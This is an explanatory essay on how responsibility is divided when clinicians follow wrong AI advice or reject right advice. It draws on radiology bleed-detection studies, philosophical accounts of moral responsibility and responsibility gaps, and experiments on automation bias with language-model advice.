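# Who is responsible when a person follows or rejects an AI system's advice and the decision is wrong

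## What does it mean to share responsibility with a machine that gives advice?

A decision support system is software that recommends or flags something while a person makes the final decision. Radiologists use such systems to find disease in scans, and judges in several US states consult them on parole and sentencing. The fact that the software only advises and the person decides does not settle who is responsible for a wrong decision. The person may have followed wrong advice or rejected correct advice, and these are different failures. The word "responsible" also has several meanings, and someone can be responsible for a harm in one sense but not in another.

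### One scan, four cases

A radiologist on a night shift checks a CT scan of a patient's head for an intracranial hemorrhage, a bleed inside the skull. An AI system has already analyzed the scan and either marked it as showing a bleed or left it unmarked. She reads the images, notes the AI's result, and signs a report that the emergency doctor will act on. A mistake can be fatal. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* puts mortality from these bleeds at up to 40% within 30 days, particularly when diagnosis or treatment is late.

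She and the software both make mistakes, and they may well make them on different scans. In one multicenter comparison, *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, the radiologists missed 12 bleeds, all of which the AI detected, while the AI missed 45, all of which the radiologists found. The AI also raised a false alarm on 12.65% of the scans without a bleed, compared with 0.17% for the radiologists. Advice like this is worth having but sometimes wrong. There are four possibilities, since the advice can be right or wrong and she can follow or reject it in either case.

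| | She follows the advice | She rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct report | **Error.** She dismisses the mark on a real bleed, or reports a bleed on a healthy scan that the system left unmarked |
| **The advice is wrong** | **Error.** She clears a scan on which the system missed a bleed, or confirms a bleed that is not there | Correct report. She catches the missed bleed, or dismisses the false alarm |

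A mistaken report can cause harm in two of these cases. When she follows wrong advice, the machine makes the error first and she repeats it in her report. When she rejects right advice, the software has worked as designed, and the error on that scan is hers alone. The harm to the patient may be the same in both cases. Someone who knows only that a patient died of a bleed that the report failed to mention cannot tell which of the two happened.

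Automation bias is one tendency that leads people to follow wrong advice. In a discussion of hiring software, *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes Mosier and colleagues, who define it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, define it more briefly as an inclination to trust automated systems too much. More precisely, the person gives the machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. This does no harm as long as the output happens to be right, but when it is wrong, two kinds of error can result. A radiologist makes an omission error if she overlooks a bleed because the system did not mark it, and a commission error if she reports a bleed that isn't there because the system marked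 one.

Over-reliance means accepting advice that one should have rejected, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that one should have accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) extends "automation bias" to cover both, but keeping to the definitions of that term given above, which cover only excessive trust, is less confusing. The words "should have" matter because a person may have had no good reason to reject advice that turned out to be wrong. Suppose that the bleed was too faint for a careful reader to see, and that the system had an excellent record on such scans. Then the radiologist followed wrong advice, but it is far from clear that she relied on it too much.

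### What "responsible" can mean

Discussions of what "responsibility" means usually start with a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. His essay "Varieties of Responsibility" appeared in 1967 and again the next year in his book *Punishment and Responsibility*. Hart's example, which Johnson reproduces in *Responsibility*, is a drunken sea captain who loses his ship. His role as captain made him responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. His drinking was responsible for the wreck in the sense that it caused it. Doctors thought him responsible for his actions, meaning that he had the mental capacity to understand and control them. The courts held him responsible, meaning liable to be punished and to pay compensation. The captain maintained that the winter storms were responsible, but a storm can be responsible only as a cause and can't be legally liable.

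*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts this scheme to AI systems. It assumes the people concerned have capacity and distinguishes causal, role, legal and moral responsibility.

Causal responsibility means having contributed to bringing the outcome about. On this account, a factor need only be a cause, not the only or main one. The proposed test is whether the factor was a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a group of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without that factor. Suppose a bleed is missed because the system leaves it unmarked, the radiologist only glances at unmarked scans, and the hospital has no second reader. If the system had marked the scan, she would have looked properly, and the other conditions would not have been enough to cause the miss. The missing mark is therefore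 a cause, and so is her glance. But if she never checked the system's result and missed the bleed because she was tired, the missing mark is not a cause, even though both the advice and her report were wrong.

Role responsibility is the set of duties that comes with a position. A radiologist, for example, has a duty to examine the images and report what they show, and she has it before anything goes wrong. We know from her role what to expect of her, but not yet whether she failed to do it.

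Legal responsibility, or liability, means that the law requires someone to answer for the harm, usually by paying compensation. Liability for negligence depends roughly on whether that person took reasonable care. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a necessary condition of liability, but *What's my role?* (2024) points out that one can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution. Someone must still have caused the harm, but a hospital, for example, may have to pay for its radiologist's negligence even if nothing the hospital did led to the mistake.

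A person is morally responsible for an outcome when it is fitting to blame or praise her for it. Porter and colleagues distinguish two kinds of moral responsibility, attributability and accountability. An outcome is attributable to a person if it came from her voluntary agency, so that it makes sense to ask for her reasons. She is accountable for it, and so open to resentment or demands for an apology, only if she also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people expect of one another. A radiologist who reads a difficult scan with great care and gets it wrong may owe the family an explanation without deserving their anger. Porter and colleagues apply neither category to the software because it cannot choose to act otherwise. Most philosophers share this position, though a few dispute it.

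A person can cause harm without deserving blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the case of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. It may be wrong to blame her for it. People easily lose sight of this when they argue that someone is responsible because she signed a report. Her signature shows that she had a role and was probably a cause, but not that she deserves blame.

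Felt responsibility, a fifth sense that is not on Hart's list but matters a good deal to psychologists, is how responsible the person who decided believes she is. It describes her state of mind, not whether she acted well. A radiologist can feel guilty about missing a bleed that nobody could have seen, or feel little guilt about missing an obvious one because the software missed it too.

J. R. Lucas criticized Hart for making too much of blame. Gardner (2008) takes up this criticism in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* and argues that responsibility, in its basic sense, is the ability to explain oneself by offering a justification or an excuse. This seems a useful correction for thinking about advice. Suppose a radiologist accepts a scan that the software left unmarked, and the scan shows a bleed. "The system has almost never missed a bleed of this kind" might justify the decision, while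 "I had forty scans waiting and had stopped looking closely" is at best an excuse. A radiologist who can say only that the software left the scan unmarked has not yet offered either.

### Control and knowledge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame for a bad outcome only if she had enough control over what she did and knew, in the relevant sense, what she was doing. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds the same two conditions at the core of Hart's book and traces them back at least to Aristotle. A machine's recommendation can weaken both her control and her knowledge.

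The radiologist's control over her report depends partly on her working conditions. The software doesn't stop her from writing a different report, and pressure from a machine is not compulsion, but Porter and colleagues ask whether a person could *practically* have chosen not to be a cause of the harm. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes a hypothetical junior doctor in a busy emergency department who is following a guideline to run every patient with chest pain through an AI system. The paper questions whether "the system advises and the professional decides" accurately describes what happens there. The doctor has the authority to disagree with the system but may not have time to work out whether she should.

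In some hospitals, the software also affects the order in which radiologists see scans. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* describes how these systems can help put urgent cases at the front of the queue, as well as assist with the reading. If the system misses a bleed, that scan may wait behind less serious ones. If the patient deteriorates before the radiologist opens the scan, the radiologist has neither followed nor rejected advice, and had no control over the delay.

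The knowledge condition is harder. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button on a gym wall, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. John seems blameless, because he did not know what he was doing. The radiologist who clears a scan with a hidden bleed is in much the same position, since she believes the patient is healthy. But if ignorance were always an excuse, it would excuse almost everyone who ever followed wrong advice, because hardly anyone knows that advice is wrong while following it.

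The standard reply is that ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for being ignorant. John may have thrown away the instruction booklet or walked past a warning sign. The radiologist may have skipped the training session on the kinds of bleed that the software misses, or signed without scrolling through the images. In such cases, they are to blame for the outcome because of the earlier lapse.

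Philosophers disagree about when she is to blame for the earlier lapse. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that the same test applies to it, and that she is to blame for skipping the training only if she was aware at the time that skipping it was wrong, or if her unawareness resulted from a still earlier wrong that she did knowingly. Few lapses pass this test, so on this view much ordinary blame is mistaken. Opponents think it is enough that she had the relevant knowledge, even if she was not thinking of it. They give the example of a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food, and who still seems blameworthy. A radiologist who learned in March that the system misses small bleeds, but does not think of it at four in the morning in June, is in a very similar position.

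Those who deny that blame requires conscious awareness of a risk have the stronger argument, at least where professionals take advice from software. If blame did require awareness, people could avoid it by not thinking about the risks, and the radiologist who paid least attention to the system's limits would have the best excuse.

Still, she can attend only to limits she can find out about. Users see little of how a system reaches its output, and how much they should trust it may depend on what the output is. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* found that one bleed detector's negative results were very likely to be correct, but many of its positive results were false alarms. A radiologist using that system should trust it much more when it leaves a scan unmarked than when it marks one. If nobody gave her the figures, someone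 else is partly responsible for her not knowing this. She also has less control than she appears to, because the power to overrule the system is of little use if she cannot tell when to use it. Some philosophers go further and count knowledge as part of control (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*).

The radiologist seems harder to excuse in this respect when she rejects correct advice, because the mark on her screen warned her. But past false alarms may explain why she ignored it. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s. One operator testified that it produced many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she had become used to ignoring them and so failed to notice when the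 machine was set to deliver an overdose. Even if only the person makes a mistake when she rejects a correct warning, the machine's earlier behavior may have contributed to it.

### The other parties

The radiologist is only the last person to handle the scan before the report goes out. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) examined a bleed detector in a British teleradiology practice, where radiologists read scans remotely for other institutions. The scans came from 44 hospitals, and the researchers worked for the teleradiology company and a software developer. A developer tests its system and knows, or should know, where it fails. A hospital or employer chooses the software, trains the staff and decides how many scans one person reads in a shift.

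Regulators have duties too. In 2016 the US Congress exempted some decision support software from regulation as a medical device, but the exemption does not cover software that analyzes medical images, as the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore still regulates bleed detectors. The agency's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), warns of clinicians relying too heavily on software, especially when time is short, according to a summary by another law firm, AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*.

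When many people contribute to an outcome, it is difficult to say who was responsible for what. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The Therac-25 overdoses, which contributed to three deaths, resulted from software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and a weak response to accident reports. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analyzed the case, concluded that it was hard to blame any single person.

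When several people contribute to a wrong decision, each can still be fully to blame for their own part. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum distinguishes liability, which is about finding someone to pay and may excuse everyone else once that person is found, from accountability, which applies to everyone involved. Compensation has to add up to the victim's loss, so if the developer pays more, the hospital can pay less. Blame has no fixed total, so a developer who is fully to blame for concealing a known defect doesn't make a radiologist who signs without looking any less to blame.

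## Can the computer itself be responsible?

Software that misses a bleed can help cause a radiologist's mistaken report. Philosophers have debated since at least the 1980s whether software can also deserve blame. Blaming the software would not automatically excuse anyone else, but it might change how people treat the radiologist, which is one reason some writers want to hold machines responsible.

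### Boulders and beliefs

*Human agency and responsible computing* (Friedman and Kahn, 1992; reprinted in Weckert, 2007) gives an early argument against blaming computers. It compares two cases in which a boulder rolls down a mountain and kills a hiker. In one, the ground shifted under the boulder. In the other, someone who wanted the hiker dead pushed it, knowing what would happen. The ground and the murderer both caused a death, but we blame only the murderer. Friedman and Kahn think this is because only the murderer had beliefs, desires and intentions. If responsibility requires such states of mind, a computer can be responsible only if it has them.

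The computer scientist John McCarthy claimed that even a thermostat has beliefs about whether a room is too hot. Friedman and Kahn see two ways to defend such a claim. One is to say that human beliefs and choices don't cause our actions, so people are no different from machines. They reply that nobody can disprove this, but nobody has good reason to believe it either, and we could hardly live without distinguishing accidents from deliberate harm. The other is to say that machines have real beliefs, or will have them. Friedman and Kahn answer this with John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese has baskets of Chinese symbols and an English rule book. By matching shapes, he produces answers that seem to come from a native speaker, but he still doesn't understand them. Searle argues that a computer likewise handles symbols without understanding them.

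This relies heavily on a contested argument. Searle's original article appeared with 26 commentaries, and Friedman and Kahn say only that he has defended himself well. They also limit their conclusion to computers as people could conceive of them in 1992. But other objections to blaming machines do not depend on Searle's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one from Robert Sparrow and Peter Asaro, who point out that a computer cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. Even a machine with beliefs would be a strange thing to blame if it could not suffer.

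Friedman and Kahn were mainly interested in design. They worried that a computer can make its users feel less like agents, and that it can appear to be an agent itself. Their main example was APACHE, a computer model of when to withdraw life support from intensive-care patients, which doctors were not yet using clinically. Some of its researchers wanted it only to advise. Friedman and Kahn imagine that if it advised well for years, staff might come to trust it and begin to act on its recommendations almost automatically. Eventually even an experienced physician might find it hard to disagree with APACHE, because that would mean disagreeing with the medical community. APACHE would then be making the decisions in practice, although officially it would still be an adviser.

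This thought experiment is not evidence that such a drift occurs, but Friedman and Kahn do cite one relevant study, of a simulated failure at a nuclear power plant. The operators had been instructed about the limits of their expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, yet they expected it to know about the cooling failures without being told. Friedman and Kahn recommend that designers involve future users in the design and avoid making systems that imitate people. By that standard, an assistant that gives good advice in the first person and in a friendly tone is still badly designed.

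### Why students blamed the computer

In *It's the Computer's Fault*, Friedman and Millett (1995) investigated whether people mean it when they blame a computer. They interviewed 29 computer science undergraduates at a Californian university for an hour and a half each. All were men because the researchers could not find enough women studying the subject.

The students considered two cases. In one, a system that administers radiation treatment mistakenly overdoses a cancer patient. In the other, a system that rates job seekers mistakenly rejects a qualified worker. Each case had three versions. Either the system ran without human involvement, someone with little authority or expertise operated it (in the radiation case, a hospital orderly), or someone with both authority and expertise oversaw its use (the attending physician).

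Most of the students (79%) thought that computers can make decisions, and 45% thought that they can have intentions. 83% attributed at least one of these abilities to computers, and 41% attributed both. Every student who said that computers make decisions added that they do so differently from people. Nearly all the students, on either side, pointed out that computers follow fixed procedures. They seem to have disagreed more about the meaning of "decision" than about computers, since some thought that following a procedure could count as deciding, while others thought that the programmer had already made the decision.

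On average 21% of the students, or about six people, consistently blamed the computer for the error. Neither the type of case nor the level of human involvement made a significant difference. But so few students blamed the computer that the study could have missed quite a large difference, and it was much smaller than recent experiments on blame for AI. Its result therefore doesn't show that people blame a machine just as much when a doctor is in charge of it.

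The students' reasons are more informative. Friedman and Millett compared what the students said about the computer with what they said about the designer, the operator and the organization's administrators. The percentages below are shares of the reasons given, averaged over all the cases.

| | The computer | People |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasons for blaming** | It took part in the events that led to the harm (96%) | They fell below a reasonable level of performance, for example through negligence (80%) |
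| **Reasons for not blaming** | It lacks the kind of agency that blame requires (97%) | They performed as well as one could expect (55%), or they deferred to an authority (41%) |

Friedman and Millett conclude that even some people who know a lot about computers hold the machines at least partly responsible for errors, but their data support a weaker conclusion. Students who blamed the computer almost always pointed out that it had helped to cause the harm, which is also true of the shifting ground in the boulder story. When they blamed people, they usually said that the people should have done better. The students seem to have used "blame" to mean causal responsibility for computers and moral responsibility for people.

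Students also excused people on the grounds that someone might defer out of habit, for lack of autonomy, or because the authority had more power or knowledge. A doctor who follows wrong advice from software could offer any of these excuses. The published results don't separate deference to a computer from deference to a boss, so we cannot tell how many students would have excused her. No student considered a case in which a person overruled a computer that was right.

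### The case for holding machines responsible

Kari Coleman defends the idea of responsible computers by pointing to the roles they fill. When something goes wrong, we usually look for someone to blame among those who advised, decided or acted, and computers now do all three. The role of adviser matters most here. If a senior colleague had told the radiologist that the scan was clear, we would ask whether he had looked at it carefully, even though she signed the report. Coleman thinks we fail to ask similar questions about computers because we think of them as tools, and she would rather we thought of them as children. On her view, responsibility is an ability to respond to one's surroundings and to other people, and a well-designed computer that could learn and communicate might acquire it.

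The comparison with a child helps up to a point. Children learn from blame partly because they care what others think of them, whereas software can learn from its errors without caring about anything. We also expect parents to answer for much of what a child does while it is still learning. Coleman's 2004 entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports William Bechtel's similar view that computers could be responsible for their decisions, but people would remain responsible for preparing the computers.

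According to the same entry, John Snapper argued in 1985 that computers can make deliberate choices but are not morally responsible for them, because they cannot have attitudes such as regret. In *Responsibility for computer-based decisions in health care* (1997), he nevertheless proposes treating the computer as an agent that we can deem responsible for certain kinds of error. The two positions are compatible if deeming a computer responsible is a useful convention and not a claim about its mind. Snapper wants to spread responsibility and duties more widely, so that clinicians use computers appropriately and society benefits.

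Snapper's argument addresses a real problem, because a radiologist who must answer alone for every error has a reason to avoid even good software. But we could also relieve her by giving more responsibility to the developer and the hospital, who can test the software, train its users and pay for mistakes. The argument therefore supports sharing responsibility, but gives us little reason to share it with the computer.

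In *Responsible computers?* (2006), Stahl grants that computers lack intentions, freedom and fear, but asks why we care about such things when we hold people responsible. He answers that responsibility is a social practice whose main purpose is to bring about good behavior through rewards and punishments. In his view, we require a responsible person to be rational and have emotions because the threat of punishment wouldn't work on her otherwise. If results are what matter, we might do well to ascribe responsibility to computers whenever this has good results.

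Stahl anticipates the objection that a computer does not become responsible just because it would be useful if it were. He therefore introduces the term "quasi-responsibility" for treating a computer as responsible, so that we can impose sanctions, without deciding whether it is an agent. A court could "sentence" a system to death by banning it, or people could come to regard its use as blameworthy. Stahl accepts that these sanctions would ultimately fall on people, and he does not want them to excuse anyone. Their advantage is that we could act against a system without first working out how to divide responsibility among its programmers, sellers and users.

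A hospital can switch off a bleed detector that starts missing obvious bleeds without calling it responsible, or even quasi-responsible. Stahl also leaves open whether the quasi-responsible thing is the hardware, the software or some combination. This is awkward when a developer updates a program regularly, since the version that missed the bleed may no longer be in use when the patient's family complains.

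In a related proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders compare computers to dogs. We can correct a dog that does harm without thinking it is morally responsible. Similarly, they say, we can hold a computer accountable by modifying or deleting it. Critics reply that this draws attention away from the people who built and deployed the system.

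### Moral entities without moral agency

One of those critics, the philosopher Deborah Johnson, argues in *Computer systems* (2006) that computers are moral entities but not, by themselves, moral agents. On the standard philosophical account, an action begins with a mental state, which causes a bodily movement, which affects someone it can help or harm. Johnson thinks a computer can satisfy every part of this account except the mental state, and in particular that it never forms an intention to act.

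Johnson illustrates this with John and Jack, who both believe that Mary is about to do something terrible and want to stop her. Although they have the same beliefs and desires about her, only John picks up a nearby gun and fires. John differs from Jack because he formed an intention to act, which Johnson traces to his freedom. She admits that such freedom is somewhat mysterious and that some computers may also be unpredictable in a way that resembles it, but she replies that we have no way of knowing whether the resemblance is the right one. This is a reason to doubt that machines are agents, but it does not prove that they never could be.

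Johnson is more persuasive about why computers still matter morally. She imagines a child who steps on a landmine years after a war. No one is controlling the mine when it explodes, and no one intended to kill this child. But the mine, unlike a boulder, is the product of human choices. A designer made it to explode under pressure, and soldiers put it in the field. The same is true of a bleed detector. Its developer decides how suspicious a scan must look before the software marks it, and the hospital decides to install it. Johnson concludes that we should evaluate the designer, the artifact and the user together.

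Johnson thinks that a machine that learns is still connected to the people behind it, even if they cannot predict its behavior. In her view, someone who releases or uses a program without fully understanding what it will do is taking a risk and ought to be careful.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, had argued that it sometimes does. He begins with the traditional view that responsibility requires control. When a manufacturer sells an ordinary machine with an operating manual that explains what to expect, control passes to the buyer. Someone who burns down her house with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode.

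Learning machines do not fit this scheme. Matthias describes an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Transparency is also a problem, because an engineer can read and correct the rules in an expert system but can judge a neural network only by testing it. Matthias says there is a responsibility gap when no one has enough control over what a machine does to take responsibility for it. He argues that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face the gap.

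Matthias gives the example of a system that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this meant more false alarms. A false alarm can cause a healthy person great distress, but Matthias doesn't think we can justly blame the programmer, who did the best anyone could and whose system had known limits.

In a footnote, he considers what he calls the trivial solution, in which a human expert verifies each diagnosis and takes responsibility for it. He rejects it because the system is meant for places that have no such expert. He adds that if every machine could have an expert, nobody would need the machine. This is mistaken, because software can be worth having even when an expert is available. In the comparison of bleed detection described earlier, the radiologists and the AI missed different bleeds.

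Matthias leaves out the expert who takes advice from software, such as a radiologist. Her involvement at least narrows the responsibility gap, because the harmful act is now her report, and she controls what it says even if she cannot control what the software marks. If she rejects a correct mark, there is no software error on that scan for anyone to answer for.

Responsibility is harder to assign when she follows wrong advice. If she could have seen the bleed by looking properly, she is fairly clearly responsible. But if it was too faint to see, or her employer left her no time to look, her approval added little, and calling her the responsible expert only hides the gap in responsibility. The 2004 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes similar limits in Cass's work on expert systems. An expert user can judge the system's advice critically, but she is less responsible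 if her employer requires her to follow it or if she lacks relevant information about the situation. And when software delays a scan by moving it down the queue, no expert has verified anything, so Matthias's problem applies again.

Even then, the gap may not be as wide as he suggests. Suppose the developer knows how often its detector misses small bleeds. If it tells the hospital, the hospital has something like the operating manual in Matthias's own account and can decide whether to accept the risk. If it keeps quiet, we can blame the developer for that. The gap then covers only the individual misses that nobody could have predicted, even though everyone knew that some would occur. A learning machine may produce more accidents that are nobody's fault, but Matthias himself says that society already shares the cost of these, as when a remote-controlled vehicle is lost in a sandstorm on Mars.

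### Several gaps, no gap, or too many people

Some philosophers think that Matthias treated several problems as one. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. When a bleed is missed, perhaps nobody deserves blame. The radiologist may be unable to explain to the family why the software left the scan unmarked, and the hospital may be unable to explain it to the public. The people who build and use the software may not recognize their duty to prevent the next mistake. These problems call for different remedies, because punishing the radiologist would not help her explain the software, and a better explanation would not necessarily show that anyone was to blame.

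Others deny that there is a gap. Johnson's reasoning suggests the same, since she holds that people who use machines they cannot predict are answerable for taking the risk. Blame is also separate from liability. In *Learning robots and human responsibility*, Marino and Tamburrini (2006) discuss both, given how little we can predict about robots that learn, and treat assigning responsibility as a matter of policy. Liability does not always require control, so perhaps someone should pay even if Matthias is right that nobody is to blame. Matthias, however, says that manufacturers and operators would escape liability too.

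Maximilian Kiener goes further and argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, in which many people are responsible for the harm and the difficulty is dealing with them all. This seems the best description of most cases in which a person takes advice from software. The developer, the hospital and the radiologist each made choices that someone can examine, and several of them may have been careless. The description fits less well when all of them took reasonable care and the patient died anyway. But patients died in this way long before medicine used software, and we do not usually think that someone must be to blame.

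### What blaming a machine could achieve

Blame is normally useful because the person blamed may compensate the victim, explain what happened or change her ways, and because the prospect of blame may make others more careful. A bleed detector owns nothing, so any compensation has to come from a person or an organization. It also cannot justify or excuse itself, which Gardner's account of responsibility requires. Some software can explain its output on request, but explaining an output is not the same as accepting that one should have done better. Engineers can retrain the detector, and it may then miss fewer bleeds, but they could do this just as well without anyone blaming it.

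Blaming a machine could still have indirect effects. If doctors lose confidence in a detector, the hospital may stop using it and the developer may lose sales, which gives the developer a reason to improve it. This is roughly what Stahl hopes for. But it works only if the blame reaches people who can respond to it, which may never happen. Nissenbaum counts blaming the computer among the barriers to accountability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if we assume only one party can be responsible, blaming the computer leaves us no reason to investigate anyone else. A hospital that attributes a death to "computer error" may never ask why the radiologist had forty scans waiting, or whether anyone had told her which bleeds the software tends to miss.

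## How often do people follow wrong advice, and how often do they reject right advice?

A radiologist who makes a mistake after seeing the software's advice might have made the same mistake without it, so researchers record her first judgment, show her the advice and then record her final judgment. She makes a harmful switch if she was right at first and adopts the software's wrong answer, and a harmful refusal if she was wrong at first and keeps her answer although the software is right. The two errors can't occur on the same scans, so each needs its own rate, calculated from the scans where that error was possible.

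In an invented example, four radiologists each read 100 scans. The radiologist's first judgment and the software are both right on 60 scans, only the first judgment is right on 20, and only the software is right on the other 20.

| Radiologist | Harmful switches (out of 20) | Harmful refusals (out of 20) | Final accuracy | Final agreement with the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
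| B | 10 | 10 | 80% | 80% |
| C | 0 | 20 | 80% | 60% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 100% | 80% |

All four would have scored 80% alone. A, B and C still score 80% with the software, so accuracy doesn't distinguish A, who always defers to it, from C, who never does. Agreement is no better as a measure, because B and D agree with the software equally often, yet B makes 20 mistakes and D makes none.

Few studies of doctors count both errors in this way. Some compare the scores of people who received wrong advice with those of people who did not. Others count how often a final answer matches the software's, which includes mistakes that people would have made anyway. Even a perfect count of harmful switches is only a rough measure of over-reliance, since some wrong advice is reasonable to follow.

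### Wrong advice from language models

The most recent trials test large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that taught them to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians could see sound recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the recommendations. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

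Physicians who received only sound AI recommendations ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received some flawed ones. On a broader score for diagnostic reasoning, the figures were 84.9% and 73.3%. These averages understate the harm of a flawed recommendation, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If the flawed ones account for the whole gap in correct first diagnoses, they lowered that rate by about 29 percentage points in the cases where they appeared. This effect is large given that the physicians had just completed a course on the weaknesses of AI and were free to ignore the recommendations.

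The trial is less informative about how often people reject right advice. Physicians with sound recommendations still got almost a tenth of the diagnoses wrong, but some of them had not looked at the recommendations, so some of these errors may not have been rejections.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) measured how often radiologists followed wrong advice and how often they rejected right advice. The study asked 101 American radiologists, with almost 14 years of medical experience on average, to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked alone. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis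 with step-by-step reasoning. The wrong advice came from GPT-4's own mistakes rather than errors planted by the researchers. GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong in 25% of cases in the first format, 35% in the second (counting only the top diagnosis on the list) and 20% in the third.

| Format of the advice | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed | Right diagnoses that radiologists rejected |
|---|---|---|
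| Diagnosis only | 25–31% | 10–19% |
| List of five | 63–80% | 12–25% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% | 6–9% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation that came with the diagnosis was correct. Radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses followed its first choice in most of the cases where that choice was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors take the five options for a complete set and stop thinking of others. This is plausible, but the figures for wrong advice come from only four to seven cases per format, and some of the radiologists would have reached the same wrong diagnosis without the advice.

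Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12 percentage points more accurate than the control group. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. In cases where it was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so they would have done better on average on the study's cases by copying it, a result that a study measuring only automation bias would have missed.

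### Trusting a label against the evidence

A doctor who uses a system for months ought to notice if it is often wrong. In two online experiments, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, 2026) tested whether physicians learn from such evidence. The physicians imagined they were treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. They saw 60 fictitious patients one by one, each labelled by an AI system as either highly or weakly sensitive to the drug. They decided whether to treat each patient and learned at once whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

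In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians treated 89% of the patients whom the software labelled "highly sensitive" but only 56% of the others, and so withheld the drug from many people who would have benefited. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50 for both groups. Their average rating was 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients, which was too high, and 51 for the others, which was about right.

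In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, as 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still treated 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated the drug at 67.6 and 47.2, respectively.

Following the labels made it harder to discover that they were wrong. A physician who treats nearly all the "highly sensitive" patients sees many of them recover and has few untreated ones to compare them with. Vinas and colleagues expected physicians who liked AI, or who thought this system reliable, to be more easily misled. They measured these attitudes in the first experiment and found no significant effect of either.

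The physicians in these experiments knew nothing about a patient except the label, nobody told them that the system might be untested, and they had to keep a tally of 60 outcomes in their heads, so it would be unfair to conclude that doctors ignore evidence. The experiments also don't give a rate of harmful switches, because a label is not quite the same as advice to treat. But they suggest that experience with a system is a weak safeguard if users let its output determine which evidence they see.

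### Earlier experiments

Experiments with older kinds of AI are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much the rates can vary. In one, 38 intensive care physicians worked in a mock hospital room, where a mannequin stood in for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They prescribed doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw the doses that an AI system supposedly recommended, and prescribed again. Each physician treated six patients, for a total of 228 trials. In 76 of these, the researchers made the recommendation unsafe by setting a dose far too high or too low.

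The researchers then asked the physicians whether they would stop the recommendation if it were about to take effect automatically. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, so they would have let about one unsafe recommendation in six go ahead. The 29% is harder to interpret, because doctors disagree about the right doses in sepsis, and a physician who stops a safe recommendation may prefer another safe dose.

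In a real hospital, colleagues might have caught some of the unsafe recommendations that the physicians did not stop. The physicians could say they wanted a second opinion, though they did not receive one. In 92% of the trials with unsafe advice, they either stopped the recommendation or said they wanted one. A researcher playing the bedside nurse then tried to change each physician's decision about one unsafe recommendation. Of the 38, 36 kept their decision, but two junior doctors allowed the recommendation.

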